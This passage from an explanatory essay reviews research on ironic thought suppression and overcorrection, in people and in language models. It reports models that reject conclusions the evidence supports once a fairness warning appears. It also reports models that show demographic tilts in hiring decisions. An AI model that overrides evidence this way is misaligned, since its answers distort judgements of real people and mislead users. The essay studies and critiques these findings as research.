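The design also makes the size of the rebound uncertain. The students who suppressed first had already spent five minutes on the bear when they began thinking freely, while the comparison group started with free thinking, so the groups differed in task order as well as suppression. The counts also depend on what people are willing to report. In a follow-up experiment, students who had not practised speaking their thoughts aloud reported fewer thoughts of the bear while suppressing, perhaps because they were less comfortable admitting to them.

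The experiments have no blinded baseline either. A student who had never heard the instruction would probably have gone the whole five minutes without thinking of a white bear. Compared with that student, any instruction to avoid white bears will backfire simply because it introduces the subject. Rebound is the stronger claim that suppressing a thought makes it more frequent than it would be if the person had it in mind but did not suppress it.

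### An effortful search and an automatic watch

Daniel Wegner developed a more general theory in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). It says that any attempt to control one's own mind starts two processes, which normally work together. For a dieter who is trying not to think about chocolate, they would work like this:

1. The dieter deliberately searches for something else to think about, such as a holiday. Wegner calls this the operating process. It takes attention and effort.
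2. Meanwhile, a monitoring process checks whether thoughts of chocolate are getting through. It runs automatically, takes little effort, and goes on outside the dieter's awareness.
3. When the monitor detects chocolate, the dieter searches for a new distraction. As long as the dieter has attention to spare, the search has more effect on the mind than the watch does, and suppression mostly works.
4. If the dieter also has to remember a phone number or meet a deadline, the search suffers but the watch continues. The dieter's mind is then on the alert for chocolate and has little else to fill it, so the thought comes more often.

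*When the Antidote is the Poison*, which also sets out the theory, lists stress, distraction and time pressure as conditions in which the monitor can overpower the search. The theory covers much more than unwanted thoughts, and predicts, for example, that people under mental load who try hard to fall asleep will stay awake longer, because part of the mind is checking for signs of wakefulness.

The theory predicts that during suppression, the thought becomes more frequent only if something else is using up the person's attention. The later rebound should not depend on whether their attention was occupied, because anyone who searches for distractions may turn them into reminders of the thought.

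### Effects during suppression and afterwards

A meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) found a small to moderate rebound after people stopped suppressing a thought. The size of the rebound varied with the kind of thought and how researchers counted it. People with a clinical diagnosis did not show a larger rebound than others, though few of the studies included them. While suppressing a thought, people had it less often than people who were concentrating on it.

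Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, argued that this earlier analysis had not given Wegner's theory a fair test, because it did not examine people under mental load separately. They collected 83 effects from 31 studies. In the studies with load, people had to suppress a thought while doing something else, such as memorising a string of digits, answering quickly in a word-association task or enduring pain. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the people who suppressed the thought had it more often, or more readily, than those who concentrated on it:

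| When the thought was measured | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without load | 35 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, with load | 7 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression without load | 38 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| After suppression with load | 3 | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 |

The results during suppression matched Wegner's prediction. People with attention to spare had the thought much less often than those concentrating on it, and people under mental load had it somewhat more often.

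The large negative effect shows only that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it less than people who try to think of one, as we would expect. Wang and colleagues left out experiments that compared suppression with letting the mind wander, so their figures can't show whether suppressing a thought is better than leaving it alone.

The same choice makes the positive effect harder to interpret. Concentrating also takes attention, so people under load find it harder to keep a bear in mind. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which load made suppressed thoughts more frequent and deliberate thoughts less frequent. Part of the 0.34 effect may therefore come from people failing to concentrate.

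Unlike the other studies, most of those with load measured thoughts indirectly rather than asking people to count them. For example, some measured how much a word related to the forbidden thought slowed people down when they had to name the colour of its ink. The one study that combined load with self-reports did not find the increase. Either people under-report the thoughts they are supposed to avoid, as Wang and colleagues suspect, or the indirect tests detect something less than having the thought.

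The later rebound, the surge after people stop suppressing a thought, is the effect that made the white bear famous. It now has even weaker support than the increase under load, which itself rests on only seven comparisons. Small studies are easier to publish when their results are striking, which inflates the average effect. When Wang and colleagues corrected for this, the overall rebound fell from 0.19 to −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. They warn that the correction works poorly when studies disagree as much as these do, and they recommend large, preregistered experiments. Researchers also know little about how long a rebound lasts, because they have generally stopped measuring after a few minutes.

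### Stereotypes that return

The white-bear experiments had no comparison group that had a white bear in mind but received no instruction about it. Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues (1994) included such a group in *Out of mind but back in sight*. They showed people a photograph of a skinhead, asked them to describe a typical day in his life, and told half of them to avoid thinking about him in stereotypes. That half gave less stereotyped descriptions, so the instruction worked while it was in force.

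Everyone then described a second skinhead, this time without any instruction about stereotypes. The people who had suppressed stereotypes the first time wrote more stereotyped descriptions than the people who had not. In another experiment, participants wrote about a skinhead and then went to a room where they expected to meet him. His belongings were on a chair, and those who had suppressed their stereotypes sat farther from it.

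This is closer than the white bear experiment to employers' instructions to disregard information, because a recruiter already has stereotypes about older applicants before anybody mentions age. If the effect is general, a recruiter who tries to judge the first application fairly could be more biased when reading the next one, and an experiment that measured only the first judgement would make the instruction look successful.

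However, a review that the psychologist Patricia Devine co-wrote concludes that suppressed stereotypes rebound only in some circumstances. It identifies people's level of prejudice and their goals as likely influences. Someone who opposes a stereotype may have other ways of thinking about the group readily available, while a more prejudiced person has to search for them.

### A word that the instruction itself supplies

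A language model told to avoid a word has that word in its context, though it has no attention that can wander. *Don't Think of the White Bear* tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small (2019) to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for something like Wegner's effect. Logan Mann and colleagues assembled 5,000 prompts from a template. One prompt asked for a text about farm animals, told the model not to mention sheep, and continued with a distractor, a sentence about cows and pigs. The researchers varied the distractor's length from zero to 1,024 tokens. It could be related to the topic, nearly meaningless, or a repetition of earlier text from the prompt. They measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

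They calculated the rebound in bits:

rebound = log₂(probability of the word after this distractor) − average log₂(probability of the word after the longest distractors)

Each bit is a doubling of the probability. Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 64 shortly after the instruction and 1 in 1,024 after the longest distractors. The base-2 logarithms are −6 and −10, so the rebound is 4 bits.

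By this measure, eight of the nine models showed a clear rebound, while GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. The rebound was usually strongest with distractors about the same topic and weakest with repetition.

However, both halves of this comparison contain the instruction and name the word. Models tend to reuse recent words, and this tendency weakens with distance. If the prompt had said "Sheep are common in Wales", the word would probably also have been more likely a few tokens later than a thousand tokens later. The measured rebound may only be this fading. It rose soon after the instruction and, in every case with a clear rebound, fell by half within the shortest quarter of the distractors, as the effect of an ordinary recent mention would.

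Mann and colleagues assume that the longest distractors wear the instruction out and leave only the word's natural probability. But a thousand tokens about cows and pigs also change what is likely to come next, whatever the prompt said about sheep. Different comparisons would answer different questions:

| Comparison | Where the prompt names the word | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, short distractor vs long distractor | In both | How the effect of the whole sentence changes with distance |
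| Forbidden vs no instruction | Only where the word is forbidden | Whether it would have been better to say nothing |
| Forbidden vs mentioned without a prohibition | In both | What the words "do not" add |

The main results use the first comparison. Mann and colleagues also included prompts without the instruction, which allow the second comparison. But in their experiment with distractors, every prompt that names the word also forbids it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of forbidding the word from the effect of naming it.

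At least five of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small and Bloom-560M, also had no instruction training. Bloom-560M had one of the strongest rebounds. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how such models continue a text than of how a chatbot follows an order.

The comparison with mental load is also doubtful. People in Wegner's experiments had to perform a second task while suppressing a thought, whereas the models only had more text to process. Under the theory, load should strengthen the forbidden thought, but the forbidden word's probability in the models mostly fell as the distractor got longer.

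Mann and colleagues did find parts of a model that have opposite effects on a forbidden word. They disabled the more than one thousand attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Attention heads are small units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. About 27% of them made the forbidden word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had almost no effect. Between 15 and 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Some of these may copy any recently mentioned word, forbidden or not.

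### Traces of the forbidden concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati came closer to the third comparison. They used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, in 136 contexts. In one version, the model received only a prompt, such as a request to describe an arctic environment. Other versions also told it to include a white bear, not to mention one, or not to mention flowers. Another banned the concept without naming it, by telling the model not to allude to a large white mammal from the Arctic.

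To look for the concept inside the model, they trained probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the pattern of activity in one of the model's layers and estimates whether a given concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores in three small models were:

| Model | Concept absent | Concept banned by description | Concept requested by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
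| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The strongest version of the white-bear analogy predicts that a banned concept will leave a stronger trace than a requested one. The table shows the reverse, but the ban may not be the only reason, since the request names the concept and the ban only describes it. Putting "do not" next to a word evidently does little to weaken its trace. When the ban did name the concept, Llama's scores at the concept's own words were almost as high as for a request. In one middle layer, they were 0.83 for the ban and 0.90 for the request, compared with 0.14 when the concept was absent.

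In a few early layers the banned concept did score higher. The gap was largest when the probe used only the last token of the prompt, where the scores in layer 3 were 0.67 for a ban and 0.37 for a request. The wording may explain this. The ban ends with the name of the concept ("Do not mention white bear"), so its last token is part of that name or right next to it, while the request ends with "in the description".

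The usual order in the models also resembles the order in people who have attention to spare. In the first white-bear experiment, students had about 6 thoughts of the bear while suppressing it and 16 or more while trying to think of it. People reverse this order only under mental load, if at all. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not test anything equivalent to load, so they did not test Wegner's prediction of a reversal. Their results do count against the idea that a ban is always worse than a mention.

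A trace of a concept inside a model matters less if the model never mentions the concept in its answers. Llama mentioned the concept in 10% of its answers when the prompt said nothing about it, and in a reported 0% when the prompt banned it. However, the researchers excluded answers that broke the ban from their analyses, and only 375 of the 408 answers remain in the results. If all 33 missing answers mentioned the concept, the true rate would be about 8%, only slightly below the rate without a ban.

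Answers that obeyed the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers to prompts that never raised it, scoring about 0.285 rather than 0.27 on the researchers' similarity scale. For example, a model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. But banning something unrelated, such as flowers, raised the similarity to white bears even more, to almost 0.30. The small rise may therefore come from adding any prohibition to the prompt, and doesn't look like a white-bear effect.

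Anthropic tested a more literal version of Wegner's instruction in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence and told them either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing or not to think about it. Lindsey measured how strongly the models' internal activity resembled their usual representation of that word as they wrote.

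The resemblance was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, but both were above the normal level. Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same order, and here the sentence itself gave the model no reason to represent aquariums. The models evidently have some control over what they represent while writing about something else. But both prompts named the word, so the resemblance that remained under "don't think" may only be the effect of mentioning it.

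### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

None of these studies shows how often a model is more likely to say a word when the prompt bans it than when the prompt doesn't mention it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the smaller of the two models in Christian and Mazor's experiments. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one natural answer, a single word such as "Paris" for the capital of France or "beans" to complete "spill the". Rana gave the model each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word, and sampled 16 answers to each version.

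The most important influence was how likely the word had been in the first place. Rana calls the word's probability without the ban *P*₀. The chance that the model will break the ban then follows the curve

*p* = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × *P*₀)

where σ turns log-odds into a probability: σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). If the word starts with a probability of 0.1, the sum in brackets is about −2.67 and the model will break the ban about 6% of the time. If it starts at 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the rate is about 39%. The measured rates were 5% for words that started below 0.2 and 44% for those that started at 0.8 or above.

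The model used these words 44% of the time despite the ban, but they had at least an 80% chance of appearing without it. The ban therefore prevented nearly half of their appearances or more, so it partly worked rather than backfired. The curve describes averages much better than individual prompts. Under the ban, some obvious answers almost never appeared, while others nearly always did.

Rana then took the model's single most likely answer to each prompt and compared the prompts where it avoided the word with those where it did not. The table gives the average change in the word's probability when the ban was added:

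| Probability without the ban | Model avoided the word | Model used the word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | −2 points (942 prompts) | +41 points (62 prompts) |
| 80% or more | −90 points (465 prompts) | −19 points (438 prompts) |

When the banned word was the obvious answer, the ban lowered its probability even in the failures, but not enough to keep the model from using it. The failures with unlikely answers look like true backfires, because a word that had been improbable became the model's first choice after the prompt named it. These failures were rare, but banning an unlikely word can reduce its probability only slightly. Across all 1,004 prompts with unlikely answers, the large increases outweighed the many small reductions, and the average probability rose by a little under one percentage point.

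The table exaggerates the contrast between the two columns. Rana defines a failure as an answer that contains the word, and a word is likely to appear only if its probability is still high after the ban, so failures are bound to show smaller reductions. This definition doesn't explain the 41-point increase, because something must have greatly raised an unlikely word's probability for it to become the first choice.

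The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, which is about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or one in six. In most of those 410, the model still avoided the word. Some of the increases may be trivial, because the same prompt could give slightly different probabilities from one run to the next. The proportion would also differ for ordinary requests, since Rana chose the prompts to cover the range from unlikely to obvious answers.

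A ban can't fail just because the model gives more attention to a forbidden word like "Paris" than to "Do not", since this happened in 93% of the successes as well as 90% of the failures. The first version of Rana's paper didn't include the successes, and without them the 90% would look like strong evidence that attention explains the failures.

The difference between obeying the ban and breaking it appeared in the model's late layers. Rana measured how likely the word would be if the calculation stopped after each of the model's 28 layers. Under every condition, the word's probability was almost zero through the first 22 layers, then rose sharply. When the model obeyed the ban, the probability peaked around the 26th layer and then fell, but when the model broke it, the probability kept rising.

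In the final layers, attention slightly lowered the banned word's score, while the feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately, raised it much more. For obvious answers, the final layer's feed-forward network added 12.4 to the word's raw score in failures and attention subtracted 0.8. In successes, the figures were 9.7 and 1.2. In nearly three quarters of the failures, the ban lowered the word's probability too little or hardly changed it, rather than raising it. These failures are better described as weak or absent suppression than as rebound.

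To test whether these late layers carry the ban's effect, Rana ran the model with the ban on 250 prompts and replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the run without the ban. This made no difference up to the 18th layer. In the last layer, the swap raised the forbidden word's probability by 38 points in the successes, so it undid the ban's effect there. In the failures, the same swap lowered the probability by up to 15 points, which means that the state with the ban represented the forbidden word more strongly than the state without it.

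For that last result, Rana drew the 250 prompts equally from those with unlikely, middling and obvious answers, although 70% of all failures involved obvious ones. The sample therefore greatly overrepresents the rare failures in which the ban made an unlikely word likely. These could account for the average, so the result may not mean that naming the word causes most failures.

Rana's task is also harsher than most real requests. The model had to answer a question in exactly one word while avoiding the only good answer, so it could either break the ban by writing "Paris" or answer incorrectly with something like "Lyon". A model asked to describe a kitchen without knives has plenty of other things to write about, much as Wegner's students could think about the red Volkswagen instead.

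## Why does correction sometimes go too far?

Overcorrection produces a bias opposite to the one a person is trying to avoid, as when a recruiter who worries about being unfair to older applicants ends up favouring them. This differs from the rebound of a suppressed stereotype, in which the original bias returns. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed overcorrection in 1994 as part of a wider problem they called mental contamination, in which unconscious or uncontrollable thinking leads people to judgements they do not want.

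In an example they used later, a Ms Green argues against hiring a Mr Jones, then wonders whether his race influenced her. By Wilson and Brekke's account, she can correct her judgement only if she does all of the following:

1. She notices that his race affected it.
2. She wants to remove the effect.
3. She knows the direction and size of the effect.
4. She has enough control over her judgement to adjust it by that amount.

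An instruction to disregard information alerts people to a possible bias and may motivate them to correct it. But a judge who tells jurors to ignore a recording does not tell them how much it raised their estimate of the defendant's guilt, because the judge doesn't know either. Jurors who want to comply have to guess, so they can correct too little or too much. Wilson and Brekke found both errors in the research of their time. According to the passage quoted in *Overcoming Bias*, a blog post about their review, warning people about a bias had seemingly contradictory effects. Some people removed the bias, some corrected too little and others corrected too much.

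### Correcting by a theory of the bias

The flexible correction model, which Richard Petty and Duane Wegener developed in the 1990s, explains the scatter by what people believe. People who want to be fair adjust their judgement by the bias they think they have, whatever its real size. If they carry out the adjustment exactly, then

error after correction = true bias − believed bias

Dividing by the true bias gives *r*, the share of the influence that remains, as 1 − (believed bias / true bias). Suppose that a candidate's charm adds 2 points to an interviewer's rating. The last row shows an interviewer whom charm doesn't affect:

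| True bias | Believed bias | Error after correction | *r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | +1 | 0.5 | Partial correction |
| +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| +2 | +3 | −1 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| +2 | +5 | −3 | −1.5 | Overcorrection and backfire |
| +2 | −1 | +3 | 1.5 | Backfire |
| 0 | +5 | −5 | Undefined | The whole correction is error |

If charm adds 2 points to an interviewer's rating of a candidate but the interviewer believes it adds 5, they will take off 5 and leave the rating 3 points too low, a larger error than the original. Correction backfires in this way whenever the believed bias is more than twice the true one. It also backfires if the interviewer has the direction wrong. For example, they may think that charm made them suspicious, and so add points to a rating that was already too high.

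In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) tested the model on students at Ohio State University. The 120 students in the first experiment read an interview with a speaker who either praised them or compared them unfavourably with students at the University of Michigan, a rival. They then read the speaker's case for making final-year students pass a general examination. Before rating the proposal, half were asked not to let their feelings about the speaker influence their judgment.

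Without that request, students who had read the likable speaker supported the examination more than those who had read the dislikable one, by 0.53 on a standardised scale. With it, those who had read the dislikable speaker supported the examination more, by 0.30. A fair judgement would show no gap, so *r* is about −0.57. The reversed gap was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the change came from greater support among students who had read the dislikable speaker.

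The researchers also varied how good the speaker's arguments were. Good arguments persuaded students more than bad ones did, and the difference was about the same with or without the request. The students had apparently adjusted their answers rather than reread the case more carefully.

A second experiment, with 56 students, tested what happens when there is almost no bias to correct. Some students learned that the examination might arrive in ten years, after they had left, and had to memorise a seven-digit number while reading. Others learned that it might arrive next year and had only one digit to remember, so they had both reason and opportunity to think about the arguments. Support for the examination could range from −16 to +16:

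| | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted students, no request | 12.14 | 6.00 | 6.14 |
| Attentive students, no request | 9.00 | 8.43 | 0.57 |
| All students who received the request | 9.29 | 11.64 | −2.35 |

The speaker's charm strongly influenced the distracted students but hardly influenced the attentive ones, yet the request had a similar effect on both. Averaged over the two groups, it shifted the gap between the likable and dislikable speakers by 5.71 points in the dislikable speaker's favor. If each group had shifted by that amount, the gap would have ended at 0.43 among the distracted students, an almost perfect correction, and at −5.14 among the attentive students, nine times as far from zero as before. These figures are illustrative, because each combination of conditions had only about seven students. But Petty and colleagues also report that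 the attentive students corrected for a bias they did not have, which made the dislikable speaker more persuasive than the likable one.

Halfway through the experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State for the second year running. In the sessions after the match, which the researchers analysed separately, the request had no effect. Students who received it before the match rated their effort to ignore the speaker at 8.2 out of 11, while those who received it afterwards rated theirs at 5.1. Petty and colleagues suspect that people do not correct for a strong dislike that seems justified to them. Jurors who keep using a recording made without a warrant may likewise think their judgement needs no correction.

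How firmly people are warned also matters. *The smell of bias* compared a blunt warning with a conditional one in three studies with 333 students. Students given the blunt warning were told that the context was biasing their judgements and were asked to correct for it, but weren't told what the influence was. They corrected under all conditions. Students given the conditional warning were asked to correct only if they felt that something might be biasing them, and they did so when the source of bias was obvious but not when it was subtle. A blunt instruction therefore makes people correct for biases they would otherwise miss, but it risks making them correct for biases they don't have.

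### Subtracting part of one's own view

Leonard Martin proposed a different account of how people overshoot, starting with his dissertation, *Categorization and Differentiation* (1984). In Martin's account, the context first influences people's reactions. If they then decide that it shouldn't, they try to subtract its influence. But they can't tell how much of a favourable feeling came from the context, so they also subtract some of the reaction they would have had anyway.

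Say you would rate an applicant 3 points above average on the evidence, and a colleague's praise lifts that to 5. You try to remove the effect of the praise, but you mistake some of your own good opinion for your colleague's influence and take off 4 points. The applicant ends at 1, which is 2 points too low. You can overcorrect this way even if you have no mistaken belief about how much praise sways you.

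Subtraction takes attention and motivation, so Martin's account predicts that distracted or indifferent people will stay biased, while careful people will sometimes correct past the baseline.

The two accounts differ on which way a correction can move a judgement. Subtracting a reaction always moves the judgement away from the context, but under the flexible correction model, people can also move it towards the context. Someone who has just read about Hawaii may think that an ordinary seaside town now looks worse than it should, and raise its rating. Petty and Wegener (1993), in an earlier article also titled *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, found corrections of this kind. Martin's account does not explain them, though it could still be right about many cases in which people do subtract.

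*Overcorrection* (2004), a law review article, describes a hiring experiment that fits either account. One job candidate had two positive letters of recommendation. Another had two positive letters and a negative one, which later turned out to be irrelevant. Without that letter, the candidates were equal on paper, but participants thought the second candidate was better. They may have overestimated how much the negative letter had lowered their opinion, or they may have dismissed some of their own doubts along with it.

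### Jurors who think hard

Sommers and Kassin (2001), in *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, looked for overcorrection in a mock trial with an incriminating wiretap. They also measured jurors' need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Only jurors with a high need for cognition repeated the pattern from Kassin and Sommers's earlier experiment, disregarding the wiretap when the judge excluded it as unreliable but not when the judge excluded it because it had violated the defendant's rights.

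Those jurors also showed signs of overcorrecting. When the judge excluded the wiretap as unreliable, they thought the defendant was less likely to be guilty than did similar jurors who had never heard of it. In the earlier experiment, the same kind of ruling had brought the average exactly to its baseline, but that average could have hidden overcorrection by some jurors.

The result fits Martin's prediction about people who are willing to make an effort, and the flexible correction model also requires people to be willing and able to correct. But the result might not show overcorrection, because a juror who learns that the prosecution relied on a worthless recording could reasonably wonder why it had nothing better and think guilt less likely. Jurors seem to draw a similar conclusion from objections. An experiment could test this explanation by having a court clerk, instead of the prosecutor,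 introduce the bad recording by mistake.

*Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applied the flexible correction model to jury instructions in general. If the model is right, two jurors equally swayed by a piece of evidence can follow the same instruction in good faith, and one may correct too little and the other too much because they hold different theories about how such evidence affects people.

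### Three explanations for overcorrection in models

A language model can cross its baseline without having a theory of bias or a wish to be fair. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- The model compensates as if its bias were larger than it is, or ran in another direction. This is the counterpart of the flexible correction model.
- Training has already taught the model to favour some groups or some answers, and the tilt shows up whether or not anyone mentions fairness.
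- The model treats the instruction as a hint about which answer the user wants. "Do not discriminate" might then work like "say yes to this woman".

A wrong estimate of the bias explains a model's overcorrection only if the estimate can be measured separately from the correction. When GPT-4.1 turned against its user, for example, its average lean moved by 15.28 in log-odds. Saying that it acted as if it had mistaken a bias of 9.34 for one of 15.28 only restates that result, and any overcorrection could be described the same way. With people, researchers can first ask for their theory of how the bias affects them and then see whether it predicts the correction. Petty and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it often did.

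The role of training is easier to check. If a model favours a group before anyone has asked it to disregard anything, the instruction cannot have caused that preference, and training is the most likely source.

### Hiring decisions without a disregard instruction

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan looked at race as well as gender. For 6,006 real American job adverts, they created pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names, which were typical of either Black or white Americans. They then asked fourteen models whether to call each applicant for a telephone interview, using a prompt that told the models to act as a hiring manager and did not mention race or fairness.

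OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often, slightly above the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.6 points, and its GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear difference.

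The gender gaps reversed in the same way, and models that favoured Black applicants more strongly also tended to favour women more strongly. Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that both shifts came from the training developers use to make models fairer. The results are good evidence for the training explanation, since the prompts contained no instruction that could have produced these preferences.

The audit is weaker evidence that the direction of bias depends on a model's age. It included only one model from 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured women and people of other races over white men in the tests described earlier. The researchers also inferred the role of training from the order in which the models appeared, but later models differ in size and training text too. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B,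 released four months later, had no clear gap.

The gaps also understate how often a name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants in a pair different answers in 15% of cases. About 60% of those differences favoured the Black-sounding name and 40% the white-sounding one, so most cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points.

A reversal like this makes it risky to rely on a fixed theory of bias. An employer who remembers the bias found in 2023 might tell a newer model not to undervalue Black applicants. If the model already slightly favours them, the correction goes the wrong way, as in the row of the earlier table where the interviewer misjudges the direction of the bias. A model could make the same mistake without any such instruction if it has learned from older text that hiring software is biased against women.

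### When the wording of an advert changes the tilt

A tilt can vary. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote two versions of adverts for each of 20 jobs. One version stressed equal opportunity and welcomed people from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for polish, tradition and a "seamless cultural fit". Six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scored the adverts from 1 to 10. Playing recruiters, the models rated how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate described by little except race. Playing job-seekers of a given race, they rated their own interest in the job.

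| Race in the prompt | Recruiter, inclusive advert | Recruiter, exclusionary advert | Job-seeker, inclusive advert | Job-seeker, exclusionary advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 8.11 | 7.42 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 8.48 | 6.88 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 8.52 | 7.27 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 8.43 | 7.35 |
| Not specified | | | 8.18 | 7.45 |

When job adverts were inclusive, the models acting as recruiters scored white candidates more than a point lower than everyone else. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this prosocial overcorrection. Nobody had asked the models to correct anything, though, so they weren't overshooting an instruction to disregard information. Because this is another bias that appears without such an instruction, it gives some support to the training explanation.

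However, training cannot have given these models a simple, fixed preference for minority candidates, because the recruiters' preference for Black over white candidates shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09 when the adverts were exclusionary. The models were responding to what the employer seemed to want, which is closer to the hint explanation. This may even be sensible, since the recruiters were judging how well a job suited a candidate, and an advert that welcomes underrepresented groups gives a Black candidate an extra reason to apply.

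The researchers also ran the job-seeker task without specifying a race, which provides a blinded baseline. With inclusive adverts, white job-seekers scored 0.07 below the baseline and the other groups scored 0.25 to 0.34 above it. With exclusionary adverts, white job-seekers again almost matched the baseline, while Black job-seekers scored 0.57 below it. In both cases the models treated a person of unspecified race much like a white person, and most of the gap came from how they treated everyone else. The recruiter task had no baseline, so its larger gap could come from raised scores for minority candidates, lowered scores for white candidates, or both.

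Other audits have found biases that do not consistently favour either majority or minority groups. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 study of more than 360,000 randomised résumés in which leading models of the time scored Black men too low and Black women too high.

### Refusing a conclusion that the evidence supports

The hint explanation predicts that a reminder about fairness will change a model's answer even when the evidence settles the question. In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to this. In one of their stories, a family is choosing between two babysitters, a transgender woman and a man, and the parents distrust the one who has been a bad influence on their children. When this was the man, GPT-5.5 agreed that he was untrustworthy with children. When it was the transgender woman, GPT-5.5 answered no and warned against generalising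 from gender identity.

Deng and colleagues call this misfired alignment. They wrote 2,032 such pairs and tested 25 models on them. Their main measure is how often a model got the stereotyped person wrong when it had answered correctly about the person outside the stereotype. The rate ranged from 4.7% to 18.9%. Seven people who answered 512 of the questions never made this error.

The rate of misfired alignment can mislead on its own, because a model that makes many random errors will also have a high rate. Deng and colleagues therefore measured the opposite error, where a model accepts the evidence only against the stereotyped person. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest rate of misfired alignment, at 18.9%, but it made the opposite error even more often, at 25.0%, so it mostly looks unreliable. The figures were 17.6% and 6.4% for the full GPT-5.4, and 10.7% and 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, so those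 two models did lean towards protecting the stereotyped group. These prompts also contained no disregard instruction, which suggests that the lean comes from training.

To test the effect of training more directly, the researchers compared three models before and after instruction training. The rate of misfired alignment rose from 1.3% to 6.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.6% to 6.3% in Gemma-3-27B. It fell in Mistral-7B, but that comparison means little because, before instruction training, the model answered no to 78% of the questions about the person outside the stereotype.

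The increase in misfired alignment in Llama is less convincing than it looks. The right answer to every question was yes, and before instruction training Llama said yes to 98% of the questions about the person outside the stereotype. A model that always says yes will never show misfired alignment, regardless of the story. After instruction training, Llama made both kinds of error at the same rate, 6.2%, and was equally accurate about both groups. Training seems to have made it more reluctant to say anything bad about anyone, rather than more protective of stereotyped groups.

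For the hint explanation, the researchers put one sentence in front of the question about the stereotyped person, such as a statement that it is not okay to assume gay men are more likely to have AIDS. The sentence is compatible with the evidence in the story, since believing what a story states about one person doesn't require an assumption about a group. Nevertheless, the rate of misfired alignment rose in all 25 models:

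| Model | Increase in misfired alignment |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 points |

The models apparently treated a warning against assumptions as a hint that the answer should be no. The effect was small in the Claude models and generally largest in small models. Deng and colleagues did not include a matching warning about the other person in each pair, such as one against assuming that men are untrustworthy. So the test can't show whether the models' answers protect a particular group or would follow any hint of this form.

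The researchers looked inside three open models and found that in 50% to 97% of the failures they examined, the middle layers favoured yes and the final layers changed the answer to no. Switching off ten attention heads restored the right answer in 83% of the failures in Llama-3.1-8B and 80% in Mistral-7B, but only 17% in Gemma-3-27B. In Llama and Mistral, at least, the model seems to have worked out the answer from the story before something overrode it. This fits the explanation that the model responds to a hint better than the explanation that it misreads the evidence.

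Some earlier results also seem more like reactions to a hint than wrong estimates of bias, because there was nothing to disregard and so no bias to estimate. GPT-4.1 changed its grades when a warning told it to disregard earlier scores that weren't in the prompt, and GPT-5.6 Luna discarded reports from participants who had no description to ignore.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

The studies above took each model's bias as they found it. Researchers could instead set the bias themselves, by fine-tuning copies of one model on decisions that favour men by a known amount, and then give every copy the same instruction to ignore gender. If the model compensates for a fixed, mistaken estimate, every copy should shift by the same amount. If it follows a hint, every copy should end up in the same place. With an estimate of 3, or a hint that leads to a lean of 2 towards women, the results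 in log-odds would be:

| Planted bias towards men | After a wrong estimate | After a hint |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | −2 |
| +2 | −1 | −2 |
| +4 | +1 | −2 |

With a planted bias of 1, the explanations give the same answer, which is why measuring a single model once can't distinguish them.

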